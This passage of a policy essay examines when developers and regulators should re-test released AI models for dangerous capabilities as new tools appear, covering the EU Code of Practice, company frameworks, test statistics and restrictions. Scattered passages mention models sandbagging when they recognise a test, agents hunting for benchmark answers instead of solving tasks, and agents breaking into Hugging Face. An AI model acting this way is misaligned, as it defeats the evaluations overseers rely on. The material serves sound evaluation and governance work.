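A result may stop mattering before it expires because newer models may reach the threshold first. Suppose the example model was among the best available when the testers measured it, and that new models keep improving at the rate Kinniment and colleagues found. With the same allowance for under-elicitation, a newer model would reach the 8-hour threshold after about five months. The old model would need 8.5 months if g is 4, and by then the best new models would be at about 15 hours. Individual releases can improve faster than the trend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated time horizon was more than twice as long.

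METR's trend also gives a rough upper limit for g on ordinary software tasks. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model, so the factor of 10 a year includes gains from both better scaffolds and better models. Unless old models benefit more from new scaffolds than new models do, g on those tasks should be well below 10. This limit doesn't apply to a dangerous task where the old model lacked an essential tool.

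If a newer model is just as easy to get and to use for harm, the older one adds little risk, and testers should spend most of their time on the newer one. But people can't always switch to the newest model, or may have reasons not to.

Open weights are the clearest case because the developer can't recall the copies. If the newest models run only on their developers' monitored servers, they don't replace an old open-weight model for an attacker who wants to avoid being watched. The assessor should therefore compare the old model with other models that people can run themselves.

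Price matters for jobs that need many attempts. For the price of one attempt with a new model that succeeds half the time, an attacker might get a hundred attempts with an old one that succeeds 2% of the time. Those hundred attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success, if they are independent and failures go unnoticed.

Lighter safeguards can also keep an old model relevant. Developers may put their strictest filters on their newest models and leave older ones unchanged because they once tested below the threshold. If the new model refuses a request, the user can go back to the old model, which now has better tools than it had when the developer decided it didn't need those filters.

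## Deciding when to test again

A developer or regulator needs a trigger, which is a date, event or measurement that obliges someone to test again. An estimate of how long a result will last doesn't create that obligation. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment on their deployed models at regular intervals, for example every three months, and before every large update. Each assessment would take account of new tools and techniques, which developers would identify by watching how customers were building on their models and following research on new methods.

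The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 97% agreed at least somewhat that companies should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment.

The proposal also covered models that had passed their tests but might become dangerous with later scaffolds or fine-tuning. Developers would monitor such a model closely for perhaps 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged in that time, they could then treat the model as posing no severe risk. But the monitoring would provide evidence only about tools that people built during those months. The three-monthly checks would have to continue, or a tool released in month 13 could go untested.

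### Calendar, event and measured-gain triggers

The three-month rule is a calendar trigger. An event trigger requires a new test when a specified event occurs, such as the release of a tool that the earlier testers assumed was unavailable. With a measured-gain trigger, testers run a small test often and repeat the full assessment if the score rises by a set amount.

| Trigger | When it works well | When it fails | Main cost |
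|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, such as every three months | Many small changes add up, or nobody is watching for new tools | A powerful tool appears just after a test | Testers repeat work when nothing has changed, and may rush it |
| Event, such as the release of a debugger that models can call | Somebody publishes an important tool openly | The tool stays private, or no single change looks important | Constant monitoring, and disputes about which events count |
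| Measured gain, such as ten more points on a small test | A new scaffold works better than anyone expected | Testers leave the new tool out of the small test, or the gain is too small to detect | False alarms, and keeping old models and tests in working order |

Testers can easily mismeasure gains when a model's weights are fixed. If they keep running the same model in the same scaffold, its score will change only by chance, no matter how many tools people build elsewhere. The small test has to use the best scaffold and tools available on the day it is run, so somebody has to track those as well.

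Testers also have to choose how big a gain should trigger a full assessment. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a 40-task test, and the developer has promised a full assessment if it solves 13 or more. If the tasks are independent and equally likely to be solved, an unchanged model will solve 13 or more by luck about 4% of the time. Monthly tests would then have about a 41% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. A scaffold that doubles the success rate to 40% would trigger the assessment 87% of the time, but one that raises it to 30% would do so only 42% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more real gains but cause more false alarms. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error but makes the test more work to run.

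The three triggers work best together. Suppose screening picks out 12 worrying tools a year and a full assessment takes six weeks. Fully assessing all 12 would take one team 72 weeks, which is more than a year's work. If the team gave each tool a one-week light test and fully assessed only the two that brought a clear gain, the work would take 24 weeks. A fixed date for a full assessment would still be useful in case the team had overlooked a tool or several small gains had added up.

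### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has detailed rules on when to test again. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological incidents or loss of control over AI. A Code of Practice lists numbered "measures" that a company can take to meet this duty.

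Some measures relevant to re-testing apply before release. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer may treat a risk as acceptable only after leaving a safety margin. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", under-elicitation, and the chance that people will bypass the safeguards. The first two correspond to g and u in the validity formula. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

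The developer explains the margin in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. Assumptions like those listed for Model K, such as having no debugger, belong here. Specific conditions are best because people can later check whether they have been met.

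Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor, among other things, the model's capabilities and affordances after release. One of the Code's eleven examples of how to do this is particularly suited to new tools: watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. If the developer sells its own products built on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too. Measure 3.5 does not require this for products that other companies build.

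Measure 1.2 adds light tests throughout the model's life. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, these tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations. The developer runs them at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power during use, or affordances. A developer that chose only training compute and stage of development would have no trigger points left once the model was finished. Affordances are the natural choice for new tools, but the Code lists them only as an example.

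Measure 7.6 is the most important for a model that is already on the market. The developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power during use.
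- The way people use the model or integrate it into AI systems has changed materially, or will.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Something has cast doubt on the tests themselves, such as a much better method of evaluation.

The last example would cover a discovery like step-by-step prompting. Under the fourth, a company may have to reconsider its own model after an incident with another company's model.

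An update requires a full risk assessment, although the developer can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the assessment before putting the change on the market. Otherwise, it should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for the update. This rule, like the one Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, suits a launch such as ChatGPT plugins better than an outside scaffold such as Auto-GPT.

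There is also a calendar trigger. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- For every risk identified, the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model that meets the Code's criteria for safety.

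The first exception is better read as not always covering a fixed model. The broader reading is hard to reconcile with the list of grounds, which gives access to additional tools as an example of a change. A developer could still argue that a tool built by an outsider doesn't count, because the list treats integrations separately and the exception doesn't mention them. But by its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The stricter reading serves that purpose better, because a developer can't know that capabilities are unchanged unless it has tried the new tools.

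The six-month rule also leaves out older models once the developer has better ones. The older models can still be dangerous if they have lighter safeguards, but they will be retested only if somebody notices that one of the five grounds applies.

### How binding the Code is

The six-month interval comes from the Code, which companies choose whether to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has a general legal duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, and has to prove in another way that it meets that duty.

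The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that companies have until 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by that date. The Commission couldn't penalise anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers.

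The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where those discussions aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

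In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. Measure 7.6 has this weakness because the developer judges whether a change is material and whether its grounds are reasonable, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that neither is true.

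### Company policies and American state laws

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company changed this to a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both produces a fourfold increase.

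Anthropic (2026) reports that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late and finding that the delay allowed better elicitation. Some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. This experience is good evidence against a comprehensive assessment every three months, but weaker evidence against the 2023 proposal, in which the three-monthly check was meant to be light.

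A February 2026 rewrite replaced that system. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, including older ones. The policy requires evaluation results for each model but doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to rerun the tests.

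Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis in two situations: when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, and when it discovers that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days. If someone outside Anthropic released a tool that made an existing Claude model more dangerous, the policy would not oblige Anthropic to publish anything until the next Risk Report.

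Anthropic could still act sooner, and a Risk Report must include any other considerations material to the risk. The policy is also voluntary and doesn't replace the law. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must treat a material change in tools or integrations as a reason to reassess a model it offers in the EU.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code and California's law. The framework allows for risk assessment after deployment, drawing on monitoring and outside research, but doesn't require re-testing. It says only that assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life. The framework's highest tier for hacking resembles the Critical level that OpenAI couldn't rule out for Astra, but it describes a "tool-augmented model". A new tool could therefore move an unchanged model into that tier, and new laboratory equipment could do the same in biology.

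The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has something closer to an event trigger. It covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply as a result. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies based these triggers on their own work, so a tool that someone else publishes would not prompt a new test under either one.

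California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has a similar limit. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. They must publish a new report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but not when an outsider releases a tool for it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety protocols and incident reports. An incident report can prompt a re-test, but usually too late to prevent the first harm.

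### Who can notice a change

An event trigger works only if somebody notices the event and tells the people who can run a test, and no one sees every event.

The developer sees the traffic on its own servers. When an application offers tools to a model, it sends their names and descriptions along with the user's request, so the developer could count how often a tool that wasn't in the last test appears. It would also see the model's calls to the tool and the results. But it wouldn't see what else the tool did, and the count could be wrong because users can rename tools. Some customers' contracts also limit what the developer may read or keep.

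A tool maker that hosts the tool on its own server sees how often people use the tool, but may not know which model is making the calls. If users run the tool on their own computers, the maker may see only the number of downloads.

Nobody sees everything people do with an open-weight model, because they can run it on private machines with private tools, and neither the developer nor a regulator receives any record. The release of a suitable tool should therefore be enough to trigger a test of these models, since the first evidence that people have combined the two could be an attack.

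In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected practitioners' complaints about monitoring (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It describes what people in the field find difficult, but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

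Participants complained that they could see little of the applications other companies build. One paper in the review found that a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the company deploying it monitors that use or passes on information from customers. Another pointed out that activity logs may contain personal data, which companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Rao and colleagues list tracking the downstream effects of open-weight models as a separate barrier.

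Participants also wanted baselines for a system's performance and "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review, in effect a measured-gain trigger. They had trouble keeping up with new features from vendors. The report leaves open how often to monitor, so intervals such as three or six months are not based on an established standard.

Incident reports don't fill these gaps. Participants said companies have little incentive to report incidents and current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. A tool that makes a model more capable but hasn't yet caused harm would rarely appear in an incident database.

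Regulators could watch for new tools themselves. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and asked for a unit to do this. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the AI Office was presenting reviews of new capabilities and incidents to its advisory bodies. Such reviews may reveal general trends, but a regulator is unlikely to spot one dangerous tool among tens of thousands unless somebody points it out.

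### One new tool under each set of rules

Suppose the developer of Model K repeats the June test with a debugger. The model still can't turn the crash into control of the server, so the developer argues that the model can't carry out such attacks. It releases Model K in the EU on 7 September 2026, as one of its most capable models, and gives the AI Office a Model Report the same day. The report lists conditions that would undermine the developer's argument, including the appearance of a public tool that turns crashes into working attacks. On 7 October, a programmer unconnected to the developer publishes such a tool as a free MCP server.

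On 14 October, the developer's staff find the tool in a public code repository. This meets a condition in the report, so the developer now has grounds for a full assessment and a "reasonable" time to finish it. The developer starts with a light test, which the Code doesn't require at this point but which quickly shows how serious the problem is. By 21 October, Model K has copied the file in four of ten attempts.

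The full assessment takes six weeks, and the developer confirms its updated report on 2 December. The Code then allows five business days to give the AI Office access, so the deadline is 9 December. The developer might seek up to 15 more business days by sending an interim report, but this extension is meant to help a model reach the market, and Model K is already on the market. If the model is still among the developer's most capable, the next routine update is due by 9 June 2027.

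The new report is due to the AI Office nine weeks after the tool's release. The Code sets a fixed limit for only the last of those weeks. The table shows how the dates change under other rules or with different facts.

| Rule and situation | What is due | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if the developer had made the tool and added it to Model K itself | Full assessment and updated report | Before the release on 7 October 2026 |
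| EU Code, if an outsider made it and the developer noticed on 14 October | Full assessment and updated report | A "reasonable" time after 14 October, then five business days to give the AI Office access |
| EU Code, if the developer never noticed it | Six-monthly update, unless an exception applies | 7 March 2027 |
| EU Code, if the developer learned on 28 October that someone had used Model K in a serious cyberattack | First incident report | 2 November 2026 |
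| The 2023 proposal, counting from Model K's release | Light reassessment | 7 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy, if the last Risk Report came out on 7 September | Next Risk Report | 7 March 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | No report specifically because of the tool | None |

The Code sets much stricter deadlines for responding to harm than to warnings. A developer must file its first report within five days of a serious cyberattack, but it has a reasonable time to respond to the release of a tool that makes such an attack possible, starting when it learns of the release. A company that monitors carefully will therefore face an earlier deadline than one that barely monitors, although neglecting monitoring breaches Measure 3.5.

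Developers can correct this by setting their own deadlines in their safety frameworks, counted from the day a tool becomes public. For Model K, the developer could have promised to screen any new hacking tool within one week, finish a light test within two and complete a full assessment within eight. It would have met all three deadlines, on 14 October, 21 October and 2 December. If its staff had taken three weeks to find the tool, they would already have missed the first two, and managers would have known that the monitoring needed attention.

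## Running the re-test and acting on the result

By 21 October, Model K had copied the file in four of ten attempts with the help of a tool that turns crashes into working attacks. Its developer now needs to know whether the tool really made the difference, and how much more the model could do with other additions. A re-test should go in this order:

1. Repeat the old configuration. The testers run Model K exactly as before, with the debugger but without the attack tool. It should fail again.
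2. Change one thing. They add the attack tool and nothing else.
3. Run the strongest configuration that a real attacker could plausibly build. For Model K, that means adding internet access, longer runs, several copies working together and the best scaffold available.

Testers compare the result from the strongest configuration with the capability threshold. If time is short, they can run that configuration first, because a success there justifies temporary restrictions regardless of what caused the success.

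### Checking that nothing else has moved

People who test a model over the internet can't see whether it is still the same model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice. Resellers may also serve a compressed version under the usual name. Other software changes too. When OpenAI removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds broke.

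New grading software can change a score even if nobody runs the model again. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-scored 800 saved attempts at τ²-bench's airline customer-service tasks after the benchmark's makers changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The new criteria reversed 77 results and changed models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. In the benchmark's telecom section, the re-scoring program misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error message.

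Repeating the old configuration exposes changes like these, but it doesn't expose a fault that affects only the new scaffold. On an airline benchmark in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations without triggering the grader. The grader scored only 51% of the scaffold's attempts, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and a 13-point gap with a scaffold built for the benchmark disappeared.

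Most of that rise came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, so the rise overstates the scaffold's skill. But in 23 of the ungraded attempts, the agent had made the required change and HAL still recorded a failure. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same fault could make a new scaffold look harmless. Testers can guard against this by reporting what share of attempts reached the grader.

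### A cheap screen before an expensive study

The light test that comes before a full assessment can be automated, so that people spend time only on notable gains. If the gain is in hacking, security experts then check whether the attack would work against a real target. If it is in biology, the next step may be a laboratory study, which takes much longer. The trial with beginners described earlier took eight weeks of bench work.

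The screen should record how far each attempt got, so testers notice if a new tool lets Model K take control of the server but not yet copy the file.

*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a way to save money by predicting the outcome of each run and stopping it early. On three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced the number of steps while preserving success rates and rankings. Stopping early is riskier when testing for dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra first broke into a browser after 29 hours, and a run like that might have been stopped long before then. Testers who use this method should let a random sample of runs continue to the limit.

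### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts in the old configuration, and testers want to detect a rise to 30%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means they will wrongly report a difference in 5% of comparisons where none exists. They also choose 80% power, which means they will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The number of independent attempts needed in each configuration is roughly

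n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new success rates. For 20% and 30%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Detecting a rise to 40% takes only about 80 attempts per configuration.

Missing a dangerous gain is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary study, so a safety tester may want to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer gains. If testers look only for rises, about 230 attempts per configuration give a 5% rate of false alarms and a 20% rate of missed gains. If they also accept weaker evidence of a rise, the same number of attempts gives 20% false alarms and 5% missed gains, which is better for a first screen.

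Far fewer attempts are needed if the model has never succeeded at the task before, because a single genuine success shows that it now can. If the true success rate with a new tool is 10%, 29 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

The formula assumes independent attempts. Testers could also reach 290 attempts by running 29 tasks ten times each, but a model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so repeated runs tell them less than new tasks would. The usual correction is to divide the number of attempts by

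1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task. The value of ρ is 0 if results on the same task are no more alike than results on different tasks, and 1 if they are always identical. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 290 attempts are worth about 53 independent ones. This correction applies when testers want to generalise to other tasks of the same kind. If they only want to know how often Model K can break into one particular network, every run counts in full.

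Running the same tasks in both configurations helps because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. Suppose the model tries each task once in each configuration and solves 15% of the tasks both times, 15% only with the new tool and 5% only without it. The success rate again rises from 20% to 30%, but the testers now need only about 155 tasks, which is still more than many dangerous-capability tests contain.

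### Choosing which combinations to run

Ten new tools make 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets. Testing every set 290 times would take almost 300,000 attempts. Even if none of the tools helped, about 50 of the sets would show a significant difference by chance.

Testers therefore need a threat scenario, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can get. In Model K's scenario, the attacker already controls one computer in a company's network and wants a file from a server. This scenario requires the debugger, the attack tool and web search.

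Three tools make seven possible sets, but the testers can run just four of them by testing all three tools together and then removing each one in turn. If removing the attack tool brings the success rate back to zero, the attack depends on it. If removing a tool changes nothing, it may be useless, or another tool may do the same thing. If the model fails with all three, the testers should still try smaller sets, since extra tools can distract a model.

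### What a re-test costs and how long it takes

Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. At that price, comparing two configurations with 290 attempts each would cost about $1,070. The team spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time from weeks to hours.

HAL's cost figures need some caution. In 133 runs that Liu could check, the reported costs were 36.5% too high overall because HAL had counted some model calls twice. The error was uneven, so it affects comparisons between scaffolds. But it no more than doubled any run's reported cost, so it can't explain the hundredfold savings that Gundlach and colleagues found in HAL's data.

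Recent estimates of the cost of a complete test are still modest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* cites a benchmark with longer tasks, where a single pass with the most expensive model cost more than $2,200. Danger tests can take more machine time. If each of Model K's attempts lasts the full eight hours, 580 attempts take 4,640 machine-hours, or about two days on 100 machines.

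People's time is a tighter limit. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), METR had 10 business days of access and ran tests that included five tasks. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), METR had the same access period but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR called both evaluations preliminary.

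Broader assessments take months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the use of AI agents inside four companies. The assessment window opened on 16 February, and METR published the results on 19 May. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project at OpenAI that will occupy six people for four months.

A two-week test fits into the six months between routine updates under the EU Code, or the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's three-month process would fill a three-month interval, and Apollo's project wouldn't fit into one. A realistic schedule would combine frequent narrow tests with a broad assessment once or twice a year.

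### Signs that a re-test has gone wrong

| Problem | Warning sign | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The old model version is gone | Its name stops working, or the old configuration gives a different score | Ask the developer to restore archived weights, or start a new baseline |
| A website or tool has changed | Many attempts fail at the same step | Keep copies of websites and fixed versions of tools |
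| The tasks have leaked | Success comes unusually fast, or the logs show a visit to a page with the answers | Discard those attempts and write new tasks |
| The test is too easy | Both configurations score close to the maximum | Add harder tasks |
| The model recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions an evaluation, or its results change when the setting looks more realistic | Make the setting more realistic and compare the results |

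Leaks can come from the model or from the testers. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. After paying for the runs, they also discovered that one scaffold had test tasks among its worked examples. Reading a few logs before starting the full series would take little effort and could catch such problems early.

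A test that is too easy can't measure what a new tool adds. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Repeating the tasks with better tools might raise the model's score a little, but the new score couldn't establish that the model remained below a higher threshold.

Apollo Research reports that, in its earlier work with OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. In a capability test, a model might deliberately do worse, and its failure would then not be evidence that it lacks the capability. Testers need to see the model's reasoning to check for this, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there.

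### Who can run the re-test

The developer is best placed to repeat an old test, despite its commercial interest in the result, because it can restore retired weights and run a version of the model trained without refusals. An outsider can try a new tool with any model on sale, but if the model's safeguards block the attempt, the result doesn't show what an attacker who got past them could do.

Companies have recently given some outsiders much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR was receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have access to Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

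METR first used the access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

The access still led to a useful disagreement. In its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

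OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring.
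- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

These agreements give less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access in its six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI decides on any requests for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

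None of the published plans is a programme for re-testing released models as outside tools appear. OpenAI describes the first assessments as focusing on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Transluce's plan comes closest, because Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, and can publish results only for released models. But the plan covers the quality of OpenAI's behaviour tests, not what new tools add to a model's dangerous capabilities.

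Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An evaluator could also use the same access after release, reserving a few days every quarter to test released models with the newest tools. This would require only the old weights, a version without refusals and the original configuration record, not access to internal messages.

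Evidence gathered after a model's release can also support its developer's case. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. METR found the original evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own later evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The evaluations are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since people who use a model dangerously have reason to keep it secret.

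### Responding when a result crosses the threshold

O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 framework lists five types of restriction that a developer can impose on a released model. The table applies them to Model K.

| What the developer restricts | Example for Model K | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only vetted security teams can use it for hacking work | An attacker can steal a vetted account |
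| Rate of use | Each account gets a limited number of requests per hour | An attacker can open many accounts |
| Capabilities or features | Filters remove working attack code, or long unattended runs stop | Defenders need the same features |
| Uses and tools | The developer blocks calls to the new attack tool | Anyone can rename or rewrite the tool |
| Availability | The developer withdraws the model | Every product built on it stops working |

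A developer can combine these restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes Auto-GPT-style agents practical for the first time. After people misuse the agents, the company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work. The limit helps because the agents depend on making many calls, though the model can still answer any single prompt as well as before.

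Rate limits work best against attacks that need many attempts. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker needs 69 independent attempts for an even chance of success. With a limit of ten attempts a day, that takes about a week, which gives the developer time to notice. The same limit would barely help against an attack that works half the time.

Model K's developer shouldn't wait for the full assessment on 2 December before acting. Four successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%, and even 12% is dangerous if an attacker can try again after each failure. The developer can immediately block the tool and restrict hacking work to vetted users, then relax or tighten those measures when better evidence arrives.

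It should then run the successful attack again on the restricted product, including with the tool renamed. If Model K still copies the file, the restriction has failed. The new configuration record should include this check because the safety argument now depends on the restriction.

So that developers can respond quickly, O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results trigger which restrictions, who has the authority to impose them and how to warn customers and regulators. Some restrictions can take effect automatically when harm could spread quickly. Contracts should allow emergency restrictions so that customers can't treat them as a breach.

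### Restrictions in practice

The closest real case to Model K's became public in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had built a hacking framework around Claude Code and connected it to tools through MCP. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The case shows that a developer can cut off a dangerous combination of model, scaffold and tools without withdrawing the model, but the attacks had already begun.

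Other companies have restricted features or gone back to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers and then blocked such edits for everyone.

All three companies acted after misuse or complaints, not because a result from a scheduled re-test had crossed a capability threshold. These cases show that developers can impose restrictions quickly, but not that they would do so because of a test result alone, before anyone had been harmed.

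Withdrawing a whole model gets harder as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples of shutdowns. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers could have built anything on either model in that time, but a model on sale for a year may be part of thousands of products.

### When the weights are public

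A developer can't rely on any of these restrictions once it has published a model's weights, because people run their own copies and can remove the safeguards with further training. Existing copies keep working even if the developer takes down the official download page under a regulator's order. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

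A tool provider can still block the dangerous combination when the attacker needs something the provider controls, such as a laboratory's robots, synthetic DNA or a service on the provider's servers. The provider can check the customer and refuse the order without knowing which model wrote it, so a single check covers both open and closed models. The check fails if another provider will take the order without checking the customer.

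Such a check can't help with Model K's attack tool, because the tool is free software that people can copy as easily as the weights. If Model K's weights were public, the developer could only warn the likely targets, help them fix the flaw and consider the result before publishing the next model. A re-test of an open-weight model is therefore useful mainly to defenders, who need the result early enough to act on it.

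### The cost to legitimate users

Security staff use debuggers and attack tools to find flaws before criminals do, so restrictions on Model K would affect them too. Suppose 100,000 people use the model with a debugger and ten of them are attackers. A filter that blocks nine of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would stop about 1,000 legitimate users, while blocking debuggers altogether would stop nearly 100,000.

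Vetting reduces this harm for people who can prove what they do, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may have no employer to vouch for them. While they wait for approval, their software stays less well protected. A developer should count this reduced safety among the restriction's drawbacks, along with the lost sales.

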